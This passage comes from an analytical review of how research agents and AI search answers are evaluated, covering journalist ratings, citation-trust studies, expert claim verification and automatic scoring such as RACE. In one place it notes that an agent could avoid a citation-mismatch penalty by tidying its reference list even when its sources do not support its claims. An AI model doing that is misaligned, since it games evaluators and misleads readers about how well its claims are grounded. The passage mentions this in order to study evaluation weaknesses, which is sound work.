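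### Rating a story "if true"

One explanation is that the journalists weren't asked about grounding. A high score for public impact means the consequences "would matter at significant scale if true", and none of the seven items requires checking a claim.

Suppose one agent reports that a spring offensive doubled deaths in the North, and another reports that deaths there doubled but that the events table can't show why. The first report is a better story and would probably score higher for conflict and stakes, even though the table doesn't support its explanation. With a rubric like this, a large difference in database use could easily leave most of the ratings unchanged.

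Originality may be an exception, because the rubric gives credit for new findings and fresh evidence, and an agent that queries the database can find patterns no news story has reported. But the journalists' comments suggest the argument mattered more. In 32.5% of comments they praised DataSTORM for a clear, distinctive angle, and in 40% they criticised OpenAI's agent for weak theses and passive summaries of existing work.

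DataSTORM's instructions encourage that kind of angle. Its thesis prompt specifies a title of at most ten words, like a magazine cover line, that takes a position an informed reader could dispute. The journalists didn't rate a version of DataSTORM without a thesis, so we can't tell how much of its originality came from this prompt rather than the data. The two agents also ran on different models.

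### Readability and background

Readers also want a report they can follow. In 27.5% of comments, the journalists mentioned problems with DataSTORM's readability, its accessibility or how well it conveyed directions for further reporting. They praised OpenAI's agent in 20% of comments for giving helpful background and easing the reader into the topic. An agent can write good background without querying the database, so this strength may have offset some of the benefit of DataSTORM's analysis. But the comments were optional and don't show how much readability affected anyone's choice.

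The automatic scores didn't reflect this problem. Under RACE, which compares each report with a reference, GPT-5 gave DataSTORM 52.5 for readability and OpenAI's agent 49.5. DataSTORM's reports scored slightly higher overall than the expert articles. The journalists preferred DataSTORM's report to the expert article 47.5% of the time, and OpenAI's report only 30% of the time.

### Expected findings and new angles

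A report scores higher on recall when it includes more findings from an existing list, but an editor may have little use for a report that repeats those findings and be delighted by an unexpected discovery.

This doesn't explain the DataSTORM results very well. DataSTORM's reports matched the expert articles better than OpenAI's did, and the journalists still found them more original, even though the journalists had just read the expert articles. This was probably possible because the matching criteria are general points, such as how alliances between armed groups shift over time. An agent can cover them all and still make its own argument. A list of exact findings would leave less room for this, but even then an agent could report the expected findings and add a new one.

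### Forty evaluations

The study may also have been too small to detect a real preference. With 40 independent evaluations, it would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if readers preferred one agent's reports about 72% of the time. If the true rate were 57.5%, the researchers would need about 350 evaluations for the same chance. The ratings were also fairly coarse, with 55% of the paired ratings on public impact being ties.

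So the study doesn't show that readers don't care whether the agent uses the database. A better test would keep the agent and writing style the same, vary how much of the evidence comes from the database, and ask readers to rate the results. Even then, readers might judge the evidence by how it looks, without checking it.

### Citations that readers don't open

In their 2023 study of AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang had the same people judge answers and check them. An annotator first rated how helpful and informative an answer was, from 1 to 5, and only then examined its citations. These are the averages:

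| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

YouChat got the highest rating for usefulness even though its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. The correlation between usefulness and citation precision was −0.96, but the comparison covered only four systems, and their usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points.

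Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that copying explains the pattern. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations supported those statements, but the answer wasn't very useful. If this explanation is right, people were rewarding answers for addressing the question, not for having bad citations, and the systems of early 2023 often addressed the question by departing from their sources.

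Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked more directly at how citations affect people's choices. Visitors to a public website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes and modelled them roughly as follows:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta x)}}$$

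Here *s* is each system's overall strength, *x* is the normalised difference between the two answers on some feature, and *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, a model judge also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two systems were equally strong, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation would give a system a 57% chance of winning. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

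This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. A thorough answer might contain more citations of both kinds and win because it is thorough. But experiments have found that citations themselves increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, found that links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented.

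Ding and colleagues also found lower trust among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have exposed bad sources, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

People don't always prefer answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses people's choices between answers to research questions. More diverse citations raised an answer's win rate by 11.7 percentage points, but a higher total number lowered it by 6.5 points. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. These readers were more discerning than the voters in Search Arena, but readers can spot such mismatches without opening a source. An agent could avoid the penalty by tidying its reference list, even if the sources didn't support its claims.

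### Specialists who do check

Checking claims is hard even for experts. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI research reports. The specialists proposed questions in fields where they had published, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. Among the real claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct verdicts they already knew. They had made 120 of these false by planting errors, such as reversing cause and effect or stretching a result beyond what the study had tested.

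The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, but the specialists had no reason to do that because most of the ordinary claims in the reports were sound. Of their 56 mistakes, at least 33 were accepting claims that the researchers had made false.

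The result shows that an expert's approval of a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true, unless the expert had enough time and evidence to check it. The 40% error rate may not apply to ordinary reports, because most of the test claims were false by design, and a subtle planted error may be harder to catch than a typical mistake.

Huang and colleagues then made the labels revisable. An AI agent checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, it had to present its evidence. The specialist compared that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and decided whether to change it. These are the results of the first round for the 143 test claims:

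| Specialist's first answer | Agent's answer | Specialist's final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

After this round, 115 labels were right (80.4%), compared with 87 for the specialists alone and 104 for the agent alone. The specialists rejected the agent's answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and it was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to it. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

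Some of the improvement may have come from specialists checking difficult claims a second time, regardless of the agent's evidence. Measuring that effect would require a group of specialists who rechecked the same claims without help. The method also finds labelling errors only where the specialist and the agent disagree. In the first round, it fixed none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, although a better agent could challenge those labels later.

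Building the benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours. Later rounds required much less work than the first because the specialists had to revisit only disputed claims. On the test portion, the number of claims needing expert attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

### Reproducing an agent's findings

For a claim about data, an expert can go further and repeat the analysis. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that takes a dataset and a research goal, alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, and writes scientific reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to confirm or refute each one through their own analysis or literature search. The scientists didn't see the agent's code or the papers it had cited, so its reasoning couldn't influence them.

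| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(The paper gives the percentages and the total of 102, and these are the counts that fit them.)

The syntheses were less reliable than the overall figure suggests. With only 19 of them, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than for data analysis. Readers also tend to find statements that combine results the most interesting. The thesis of a DataSTORM report is a synthesis of this kind, and it seems to be what impressed the journalists. But when Liu and colleagues checked claims by hand, they checked only numbers, so the thesis could be wrong even if most of those numbers were right.

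Reproducing a finding also can't show whether Kosmos got it from the data or remembered it from a published study.

Mitchener and colleagues also asked research groups that had worked with Kosmos how valuable its findings were. On average, the groups estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them 6.14 months. A separate estimate, based on the number of papers read and analyses run, came to 4.1 months. These figures may help someone decide whether to use the system, but they don't measure accuracy. A group could value a promising synthesis that later failed a check, and the count of papers and analyses would be the same whether the conclusions were right or wrong.

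### When automatic scores agree with experts

There is evidence that automatic scores can track human judgement fairly well. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced RACE and tested it on reports by four agents on 50 Chinese-language tasks. Three experts in the relevant field scored each report, and more than 70 experts took part overall. For every pair of reports on the same task, the researchers checked whether RACE and the experts' average score ranked the same report higher.

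RACE agreed with the experts on 71.33% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 68.44%. Simply asking the judge model for a score gave 58.89% agreement, so RACE's task-specific criteria and reference report improved agreement considerably. Results were similar with three other judge models, with agreement ranging from 68.11% to 70.89%.

Du and colleagues conclude that RACE can evaluate research reports reliably. It seems about as good as one more expert at predicting which report experts will prefer. But its lead over the experts' own agreement is less than three points on 300 pairs, which could be chance. The comparison may also favour RACE. If the human figure compares individual experts with each other, RACE had the easier task of matching an average of three experts' scores, which cancels out some of their individual differences.

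The researchers also report a correlation of 99.54% between RACE's average scores and the experts'. This correlation is based on only four data points, one for each agent, and even the simple prompt reached 98.89%. Within individual tasks, the correlation averaged about 60%, after they left out the 13 tasks on which the experts agreed least.

An automatic score that agrees well with experts on average can still disagree with particular experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed on only 55.0% of labels when judging research reports, and automatic scores matched some experts' preferences much better than others'. Each expert seemed to have a different idea of a good answer, so an automatic score can at best predict an average of those ideas.

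RACE removes citations before the judge reads a report. The experts scored comprehensiveness, depth, readability, instruction-following, and overall performance. RACE's agreement with these scores validates it as a measure of how good a report seems, but doesn't show that the report's claims are true or that they came from the agent's sources.

Du and colleagues measure citation accuracy separately, and it often differs from quality:

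| System | RACE quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 77.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 93.68% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.22 | 39.36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.48 | 94.04% |

The two middle systems had almost the same quality score, but one cited accurately more than twice as often as the other. Across all 16 systems in the study, the correlation between quality and citation accuracy is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems.

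The scores also responded differently when other researchers rewrote the tasks. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), stricter prompts left RACE scores largely unchanged, while citation accuracy fell for most systems. The paper attributes the stable scores to RACE comparing every report with a reference report by the same Gemini agent. If harder tasks make both reports worse, the relative score can stay the same.

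Du and colleagues validated the citation score differently, by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs of a statement and a cited page. The judge agreed in 96% of the cases where people found support and 92% of those where they didn't. This is much better evidence about grounding than agreement on overall quality, because the people answered the same question as the judge. However, it applies only to web citations.
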